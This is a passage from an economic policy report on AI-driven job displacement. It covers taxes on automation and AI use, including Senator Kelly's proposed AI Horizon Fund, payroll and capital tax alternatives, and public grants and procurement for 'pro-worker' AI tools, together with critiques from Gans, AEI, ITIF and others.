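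Holtmann, Braun and colleagues found that investment in automation then dropped sharply in industries where many firms lost part of the credit, and that the affected firms employed more people. Firms with easy access to finance moved money away from robots, while those short of finance cut investment altogether. ITIF reports that Korean industries installed 28% fewer robots than their Japanese counterparts, but that the average effect on employment was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

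A drop of 28% is surprisingly large, because losing two percentage points of credit adds only $2,000 to the cost of a $100,000 robot. Other events in Korea's robot-using industries may explain part of it. Japan also isn't a neutral comparison, because it has had a similar credit. Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito (2024) found in *Robots on Sale* that Japanese firms eligible for that credit bought more robots.

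Korea's experience suggests that firms respond to how automation is taxed. It is weaker evidence that taxing automation saves jobs, and it doesn't show what happened to workers aged 50.

### When theory supports a tax on automation

In standard tax theory, a government should tax people's incomes or spending and leave firms to produce as cheaply as they can, so that there is more to share. The case for taxing automation depends on the government having no better way to help people who lose out.

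In *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles consider workers in routine jobs who are too far into their careers to change occupation. Taxing robots supports these workers' wages until they retire. After that the best tax is zero, since younger people can choose other occupations from the start. Costinot and Werning base the right tax on how much a technology widens wage gaps. They show that the tax may shrink as automation spreads, even while inequality grows.

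Beraja and Zorzi start from two problems that displaced workers face: changing occupation is slow, and few people can borrow to live on while they do it. Firms ignore these problems when they automate, so slowing automation can make the economy more efficient. This can justify a tax on automation even if the government doesn't want to redistribute income. Wage insurance and paid study would ease the same problems, so they weaken this case for a tax but don't remove it.

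These arguments apply especially well to mid-career workers, but they mostly support a temporary tax during the transition. A permanent tax would also slow technology that later generations could adapt to.

### Senator Kelly's bill

Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced the Make AI Work for Americans Act on 24 September 2026. It would create three taxes on the largest technology companies, covering their digital advertising revenue, the use of their AI and the "excess profits" of AI firms, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026). The money would go into an AI Horizon Fund. Congress would start the fund with $30 billion, which the fund would repay to the Treasury over time.

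The fund would provide grants for paid training positions that lead to jobs relying on human judgment, trust and physical presence. It would also support small businesses and raise unemployment benefits to at least 75% of previous wages for 26 weeks. The Teamsters union and Erika McEntarfer, a former head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, back the bill, according to Senator Mark Kelly's *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026). The bill had no co-sponsors when Kelly introduced it.

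The new benefit would be a large improvement in most states. Without a cap, a clerk who had earned $44,000 a year would get about $635 a week, or $16,500 over 26 weeks, compared with California's current maximum of $11,700. The initial $30 billion would cover the full benefit for about 1.8 million people at that wage, if the fund spent nothing on its other programmes.

It would also give the clerk less reason to take a lower-paid job quickly, because a $36,000 job pays only $58 a week more than her benefit. Wage insurance that covered half of her pay cut would add $77 a week. Kelly's training posts might also help, provided they led to nursing or similar jobs and not just to low-paid care work.

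The three taxes have different weaknesses as sources of money. Advertising revenue is large and easy to measure, but it has little to do with whether AI replaces workers. An excess profits tax would exempt the ordinary return that investors need, so it should discourage investment less than a tax on all revenue. But Ramzanali reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI aren't profitable, so at first the tax would have to rely on older companies such as Microsoft and Alphabet. When Roll Call asked how much the taxes would raise each year, Kelly's office didn't immediately answer.

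### Taxing AI by the unit

A tax per unit of use works like a fuel duty. The provider pays the government a fixed amount for each unit it supplies, so the tax becomes a larger share of the price as AI gets cheaper. A 20-cent tax on a service that costs $10 is 2% of the price, but it rises to 20% if the price falls to $1. Casar's bill would instead take a percentage of AI revenue or of the value of tokens.

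Kelly's bill taxes "computational processing" in units of 10 kilobytes of binary data, according to the tax columnist Leahey (2026), but the amount of data may not reflect how much paid work AI replaces. Plain English takes roughly six bytes a word, so a 1,700-word legal memo would count as about one unit. A 2-megabyte picture would count as 200 units, although the memo may replace far more paid work.

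Therefore, no single rate could cancel the tax advantage of software over workers. A program that writes 200 claims letters of 300 words every working day would produce about 9,000 units a year. To raise the $15,180 that the government collects on a clerk earning $60,000, the tax would have to be about $1.70 a unit. At that rate, the tax on one 2-megabyte picture would be about $340.

The tax also applies equally to AI that helps workers and AI that replaces them. An insurer that uses AI to draft letters and dismisses two clerks would generate the same tax as one that uses it to draft as many letters and keeps all its staff. A nurse who uses AI to write up her notes would add to her hospital's bill, even if the tool left her more time with patients.

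Korinek and Lockwood, in an article published by Brookings, make a different distinction. They would separate AI services that consumers use directly from AI that firms use to produce other things. Taxing the first resembles a sales tax, whereas taxing the second raises the cost of production. This distinction is easier to apply, because a provider usually knows whether its customer is a business. But it would exempt exactly the uses that might displace workers. (Korinek has an unpaid advisory role at Anthropic.)

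A charge on job losses would target the problem more directly. Ramzanali's list includes a layoff tax and a surcharge on employers for displaced workers, and neither requires officials to measure AI use. But firms could avoid both by not replacing people who leave, and so far employment in exposed occupations has fallen because firms are hiring fewer young people. Such a charge might also discourage employers from hiring anyone they might later have to dismiss, including older applicants.

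### Who would pay, and how firms could avoid it

The company that sends an AI tax to the government doesn't necessarily bear the cost. If an AI provider has strong competitors and thin profits, it has to raise prices for the firms that use AI. Those firms may pass the increase on to customers, or buy less AI and keep more staff. A provider with few rivals and high profits can absorb more of the tax, in which case its shareholders pay. Workers who depend on AI tools could also lose if their employers stop paying for the tools.

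A narrow tax on AI use is easy to avoid. A large firm could download a freely available model and run it on its own computers, where no outside provider would count the units. It could also buy the service from a foreign company or from one too small for the tax to cover. If the tax depends on file size, a provider could compress its output and pay less tax on a picture that replaces the same amount of work. Taxing business users as well as providers would close some of these gaps, but inspectors would then need to know what each firm's computers are doing.

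An expert quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* asks how anyone could identify a single token when software can divide and rearrange data without limit. In the same article, Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office, argues that existing taxes on income and consumption can handle AI.

Other critics object to the aim as well as the definition. The Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* warns that taxing computing power would slow innovation and reduce productivity. Lawmakers who want to give workers time to adjust, however, intend some slowing. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, complain that Congress has started choosing taxes before deciding what they are for. A tax meant to raise steady revenue should be hard to avoid and shouldn't change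 behaviour much. A tax meant to prevent layoffs works only if firms change their behaviour, so the better it works, the less money it raises for displaced workers.

### Taxing capital income or cutting payroll taxes

In the most disruptive scenario that Dynan and colleagues consider, AI raises annual productivity growth by one percentage point, unemployment ends up two points higher and labour force participation four points lower. All the additional income goes to owners of capital in the richest fifth of households.

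The government would collect much less from that income than if some of it were wages. They assume that half would come from new investment, taxed at an effective rate of about 10%, and half from existing assets and unusually high profits, taxed at 28%. The average is 19%, which they reduce to 15% to allow for tax evasion. By comparison, households in the richest fifth pay about 26% on their income overall.

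After 30 years, federal debt would be lower than current projections by 49% of national income. If the same growth also raised the wages of the richest fifth, it would be lower by 94% of national income. These are scenarios, not forecasts, but they show how much the money available for displaced workers could depend on how capital is taxed.

Higher taxes on corporate profits, capital gains or inherited wealth would recover some of that revenue without anyone having to define AI. But they would reduce saving and investment, and some capital would move abroad unless other countries raised their taxes too. A tax on consumption would be harder to avoid. Muresianu, in *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel*, favours moving towards consumption taxes whatever happens with AI, along with better tax treatment of worker training. People on low incomes would also pay a consumption tax unless the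 government exempted a basic amount of spending, an option Dynan and her co-authors mention.

Cutting taxes on work would directly reduce the cost of employing people. Dynan and her co-authors estimate that abolishing payroll taxes would lower it by about 15%. The insurer could then employ its clerk at the same take-home pay for $54,900 instead of $64,590. Software priced at $49,410 would still be cheaper than the clerk, but the insurer would no longer save money by buying software for $60,000.

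If Congress cut payroll taxes, it would have to replace the money they raise for Social Security and Medicare. Funding the programmes from general taxes could weaken the sense that workers have earned their benefits. Limiting the cut to pay below a certain level would cost less and would help clerks and care workers more than the better-paid professionals whose work is also exposed to AI.

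## Public grants and purchasing for tools that make workers more productive

A tax on AI use applies equally to software that replaces a clerk and software that helps a nurse. Governments could instead direct grants and public contracts to tools that help workers. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) make the most detailed case for this in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, a paper for The Hamilton Project at Brookings. They call a technology "pro-worker" if it makes people's skills more valuable by expanding what they can do. Few technologies clearly meet that definition, and critics doubt that officials could identify them in advance.

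### Five kinds of technology

The three economists sort technologies by what happens to the work and to the value of the skill it needs.

| Kind of technology | What it does | Example | Value of workers' skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | Speeds people up at tasks they already do | An electric cable stripper replaces an electrician's hand tool | Could rise or fall |
| Capital-augmenting | Improves a machine already in use | A lighter, faster cable stripper | Could rise or fall |
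| Automating | Takes over a task | A robot installs the cable | Falls |
| Expertise-levelling | Lets less expert people do an expert's task | A medical technician reads blood oxygen with a pulse oximeter | Rises for newcomers, may fall for experts |
| Task-creating | Creates work that needs new skill | Electricians learn to install fibre-optic networks | Rises |

Only technology that creates new tasks counts as clearly pro-worker. "Labour-augmenting" here excludes tools that let people do new tasks, although most policy debates use the term to include them.

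A tool that only makes a worker faster may not raise her pay, because prices can fall. For example, an electrician who connects ten sockets a day at $40 each takes in $400. If a new tool lets her connect 20 a day and competition pushes the price down to $25, she takes in $500. If the price falls to $15, she takes in $300.

New tasks have been a major source of jobs, and more than six in ten American workers in 2018 had specialties that didn't exist in 1940. But after 1980, machines mostly displaced production and clerical workers, while much of the new work was in professional, technical and managerial jobs that often required more education. Some of the new work required little skill. Amazon, for example, created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly low-paid ones in warehouses and delivery. A technology can therefore benefit workers in general without helping a 50-year-old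 clerk who has been laid off.

One of the paper's imaginary tools is closer to what the 45-year-old office worker who retrained as a nurse needed. It would let experienced aircraft mechanics practise spacecraft repairs in a simulator, then guide them through their first real ones. She gave up about $50,000 for each year of study, so a version for nursing students that shortened her course by six months could save her about $25,000, if the licensing board accepted it.

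### When a tool helps novices

Checking a patient's blood oxygen once took someone to draw the blood, a laboratory technician to test it and a doctor or nurse to read the result. With a pulse oximeter, one medical technician can do it in moments. Patients, hospitals and the technician all gain. But employers pay extra for a skill partly because few people have it, and in most workplaces those people are in mid-career.

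Say an experienced mechanic earns $90,000 because she can diagnose faults that a novice earning $65,000 can't. If a tool lets novices diagnose most of those faults, the novice's pay might rise to $75,000 and hers might fall to $80,000. Average pay would stay the same, but the experienced mechanic would lose $10,000 unless her employer had harder work for her to do.

Something like this seems to have happened to taxi drivers. With ride-hailing apps, drivers no longer needed to know the streets or own a taxi licence. Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that drivers' average earnings fell from 67% of the national average in 2000 to 55% in 2018. The number of drivers grew from about 289,000 to 780,000, or 170%, according to their notes, but by about 60% according to their main text. The earnings figure includes all the newcomers, so it doesn't measure how much a driver with 20 years' experience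 lost.

Chen and colleagues (2025) found that a tool can favour experienced people in a study of food couriers in China, who often have to phone customers to get into a building. Couriers with hearing impairments completed fewer orders and got more bad reviews than others with similar experience, though they typically worked longer hours and stayed on the platform longer. In 2024 the platform added a chatbot that turned their typed messages into speech and customers' replies into text. The gap in reviews closed, and then these couriers overtook the rest, as one would expect from their greater experience.

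The chatbot removed an obstacle that had kept couriers from using what they knew. The mechanics' tool supplies the knowledge, so it competes with people who spent years acquiring it. Many AI tools will do both. An AI assistant that had learned from earlier engineers' documents reportedly halved the time engineers at Schneider Electric spent on maintenance reports. There are no data on what happened to their wages.

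The payroll data from Brynjolfsson and his co-authors don't yet suggest that novices with AI are replacing experienced staff, since it is young workers whose employment has weakened in exposed occupations. But the pay premium for experience could be shrinking without any change in headcounts, and firms may be automating the tasks they used to give to beginners.

### Why firms might build too few of these tools

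Acemoglu and his co-authors offer several reasons why the market might underinvest in tools that make workers more productive, even though firms shouldn't need public money to buy profitable ones.

The best-supported argument for this kind of support is that firms may automate too much when workers earn more than they could elsewhere, for instance because they share in the profits of a successful product. Suppose a worker earns $80,000 but could earn only $60,000 in another job, and a machine can do her work for $70,000 a year. Her employer saves $10,000 by buying the machine, but the economy loses $10,000 because it spends $70,000 to free someone whose work elsewhere is worth $60,000. Research by Acemoglu and Restrepo finds that firms do aim automation at tasks like hers, but it covers automation in general and doesn't show that firms are turning down good AI tools for their staff.

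Other explanations concern the developers. The large AI companies already know how to sell automation software, and start-ups build what those companies might buy. Many researchers also see the highest goal of their field as a machine that outperforms people at everything. According to a panel discussion reported by MIT Sloan, electricians and teachers need tools built on reliable data from their own occupations, while the leading models are general-purpose.

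The evidence for all of this is thin. The three economists acknowledge that nobody has authoritative estimates of how much investment goes into each kind of tool, and they rely on anecdotes and their own informal assessment. They also accept that tools that make workers more productive might be less profitable than the alternatives. In the abstract of the Brookings version, they write that market failures "lead to systematic underinvestment", but in the abstract of the NBER version, *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they write only that these failures "may lead to underinvestment".

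There is also reason to doubt that the industry is stuck on its present path. *Spillovers and the Direction of Innovation* (Donald, 2025) models the switch from fossil fuels to clean energy and shows that a lagging technology can catch up by using knowledge from the leading one, without an enormous push from government. Knowledge should transfer even more easily between AI tools, because an assistant for nurses and a program that replaces clerks can run on the same model. Trade-specific data and the sales force might not carry over so easily.

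### What the government could fund and buy

The paper's nine proposals include more equal taxes on labour and software, and others cover antitrust enforcement, workers' say over AI, and legal protection for people whose work trains AI systems. The proposals on public money start with health care and education, where the government already pays much of the bill. Government insurance programmes covered 43% of the $4.9 trillion that Americans spent on health care in 2023, and 92% of spending on schools is public. A tenth of one percent of that public health spending would be about $2.1 billion a year, compared with the close to $3 billion a year that the federal government spent on all AI research between 2022 and 2024.

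Officials could set goals for how AI should support nurses and teachers, then buy tools that meet them. Medicare and Medicaid could also pay for more treatment by nurse practitioners who use AI. Agencies would need people who can judge the products, so the paper proposes a federal AI unit to advise them. States would also have to loosen licensing rules that bar nurses from tasks the tools would help them perform.

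Research grants could fund work on a problem that firms haven't solved, which is how to design AI so that people make better decisions with it and keep learning. Some combinations of person and AI do better than either alone, while others do worse. Public grants have limited reach because industry hired almost 70% of new American AI PhDs in 2020, up from 21% in 2004.

Agencies could avoid backing one favoured supplier by running competitions modelled on those of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The agency describes a problem instead of specifying a product, and rewards whoever solves it best. Most entrants would fail, and the economists wonder whether that would be politically acceptable in the United States. Acemoglu also called for "demonstration effects that prove the approach works" in a later essay, according to IANS's *AI discussion should focus on 'pro-worker' systems to avoid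 widening inequality* (2026).

### Past public spending on technology

Public money has changed what hospitals and schools buy. In 2009, when about 10% of American hospitals had electronic health records, Congress passed a law that rewarded hospitals for adopting them and penalised those that didn't. Within a decade nearly all had them. Since 1996 a federal programme has subsidised internet connections for schools and libraries, and by 2021, 95% of public school classrooms had wifi.

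Both are before-and-after figures, so they include some growth that would have happened anyway, as with subsidised training. They show that institutions adopted existing technology, but not whether the money changed what engineers invented or made nurses and teachers more productive.

There is better evidence that research funding affects the direction of invention. Acemoglu and his co-authors cite Gross and Sampat (2023) for the claim that federal money has shaped academic and private research since the Second World War, partly by building centres of expertise that outlast any single grant. Until recently, the federal government paid for about a fifth of American research and development. Its role in AI research is much smaller than its role in earlier fields, so purchasing may now have more influence.

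The US patent office has bought a tool of the kind the economists favour. Its examiners have to find earlier inventions that resemble the one in a new application, and could spend a full day searching documents for one case. The office began adding AI search features in 2021, including one developed with Accenture that finds documents similar to one the examiner has marked as relevant. By June 2024 almost 80% of examiners had used at least one of the AI features. They can now search more thoroughly, but nobody has shown that their expertise has become more valuable.

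### A hospital tender, step by step

For example, a public hospital group with 30 similar wards might want to buy an AI tool that would let ordinary ward nurses assess and treat more patients with slow-healing wounds, who would otherwise wait days for a specialist.

It pays three firms $300,000 each to build a prototype. The best two get $500,000 each for a year's trial, in which a lottery assigns ten wards to each tool and ten to neither. The winner gets a three-year contract worth up to $2 million. The total could reach $3.9 million, almost twice the price of choosing a supplier at the start, so the competition makes sense mainly if other hospitals can use the results.

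The contract would need to cover how people use the tool as well as what it can do. The nurse would make the decision, see the reasons for each recommendation and be able to overrule it. Managers couldn't use the tool's records to rank or discipline her, and the supplier couldn't use recordings of her work to build a replacement for her without her consent. The hospital would have to review the contract before installing any software update that let the tool act without a nurse, because such an update could turn a tool that assists her into one that automates her work.

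The group would then measure the results, and each measure invites a different trick.

| What the hospital measures | How someone could game it | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Wounds that nurses treat without a specialist | The supplier counts routine dressings as new work | Define new work before the trial and compare with the ten wards that have no tool |
| Healing and mistakes | Nurses pass difficult patients to specialists | Count every patient on the ward, including those referred |
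| What nurses can do without the tool | The supplier coaches them on the test cases | An independent examiner sets new cases |
| Staffing and pay by years of experience | The hospital replaces departing senior nurses with juniors | Publish figures for each experience group for three years |

The first trick could be expensive. If the hospital pays $40 for each additional treatment, and recorded treatments rise from 100 to 160 a week, it owes the supplier $124,800 a year. But if 50 of the extra 60 are dressings that nurses had always changed without logging them, the real improvement is worth only $20,800.

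A tool can also pass a fair test and still hurt experienced nurses. Suppose it raises the share of correct decisions from 70% to 85% among new nurses and from 90% to 91% among experienced ones. With equal numbers in each group, the average rises from 80% to 88%, which is an excellent result for patients. But the experienced nurses' lead shrinks from 20 percentage points to 6, so the hospital has less reason to pay extra for experience. Experienced nurses would gain if the hospital gave them more complex cases and paid them accordingly. The tool's supplier has no control over that, so a government that wanted it to happen would have to attach conditions on staffing and pay to the hospital's own funding.

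### Can anyone tell in advance which tools will help?

The economist Joshua Gans thinks the definition of pro-worker AI contradicts itself. Under that definition, the technology must expand what workers can do and also make their expertise more valuable, but expertise is valuable because it is scarce. Education also makes expertise less scarce. Universal schooling ended the advantage that literate people had when few could read, but people don't conclude from this that schools are bad for workers.

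The criticism of the label is fair, although the three economists say levelling tools have ambiguous effects on workers and never say society should avoid them. The comparison with schooling also leaves out speed. Literacy spread over generations, so few adults saw the value of their skill collapse in mid-career, whereas software can spread through an occupation in a few years.

Gans's other objection is harder to answer. He argues that nobody can reliably predict a technology's effects, so economists should first identify what the market is mispricing, as they did with pollution. He doesn't think the paper connects its policies to any such market failure. *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), from the free-market think tank AEI, adds that planners lack the detailed knowledge businesses have. Cash machines, for example, were expected to eliminate bank tellers, but they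 made branches cheaper to run, and banks opened more branches.

Tadepalli (2026), in *There's no such thing as pro-worker AI*, points out that teller jobs did fall later, when smartphones let customers bank without visiting a branch, even though the phone wasn't designed to imitate a teller. He thinks a tool's effect on workers depends on the economy around it, and above all on how much more people buy when the tool makes something cheaper.

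If AI search makes patent examiners 25% faster, the patent office will need more of them if applications grow by 40% and fewer if applications grow by 10%. Because the effect on jobs depends on the number of applications, an official awarding a grant for the software couldn't certify that it would be good for examiners.

Acemoglu and his co-authors concede much of this in the paper. They compare an AI assistant that guides cleaners with disabilities through their work with the app that Amazon uses to manage and dismiss delivery drivers. They guess that the two rely on similar technology and differ in what the employer wants from it, and they admit that they can't forecast which use will become more common. According to The Hamilton Project's recap of the launch, Autor spoke of steering AI "modestly", and Acemoglu said that government couldn't do it alone.

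Johnson was firmer at the same event, calling the industry's present path regrettable and avoidable (Hamilton Project, *Event recap—AI + work*, 2026). On AEI's point about planners, Acemoglu agrees in an earlier paper, *Distorted Innovation* (2023), that competing firms are best placed to experiment, but he argues that the market can still push their experiments in the wrong direction. In a public debate with Gans in October, Acemoglu also wrote that if AI will shape everyone's future, democratic institutions should decide its direction (posts reprinted in Gans, *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, 2026). Gans preferred to let people experiment and to deal with the harms as they appear.

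The critics' case is strongest against approving tools in advance. Paying for measured results, as in the hospital tender, requires less foresight from officials. But a trial on 30 wards can't show how nurses' pay will change once every hospital has the tool, which is the effect Tadepalli has in mind.

ITIF's *Labor-Displacing Technology Is Good for Labor* (2026) rejects the goal of favoring tools that assist workers over tools that replace them. It argues that living standards rise largely because people produce the same things with less work, so governments should help displaced workers move and leave the technology alone. It also says that most displaced workers who find new full-time jobs earn at least as much as before, but this was no longer true in the latest official survey.

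### Steering technology or sharing the gains

In Korinek and Stiglitz's model in *Steering Technological Progress* (2026), steering what firms invent does more good where the safety net is less efficient. A government that could compensate displaced workers cheaply would have less need to steer. The United States replaces little of what experienced workers lose when they are displaced, which strengthens the case for steering there. A broad wage insurance scheme would weaken that case.

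In INET's *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, Korinek lists four things to consider about an innovation: whether it helps workers or replaces them, how much of the income it creates goes to labour, how much demand grows when prices fall, and whether the affected workers are well off. He suggests that applicants for public research money could be required to assess the likely effects on different workers, though they would find these effects as hard to forecast as anyone else does.

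Officials awarding grants and contracts might also reach different conclusions about whether a tool helps workers, depending on whose test they used. One of Korinek's examples of a worker-friendly tool is an augmented-reality device that guides less-skilled people through complex tasks step by step. Acemoglu and his co-authors describe a very similar device, a helmet with cameras that guides untrained people through aircraft repairs, as their example of a tool that destroys the value of mechanics' skill. Korinek gives weight to the lower-paid people who could now do the job, but a 50-year-old mechanic would probably share Acemoglu's concern.

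Korinek and Stiglitz also find that as technology reduces the value of labour, the benefits of steering grow at first but shrink beyond a certain point, after which redistributing income works better. The time each policy takes to reach workers therefore matters. The hospital group would need a year for its trial, plus time to build prototypes, before most of its nurses had the tool, whereas a government can start paying displaced workers as soon as it has a law and a list of recipients.
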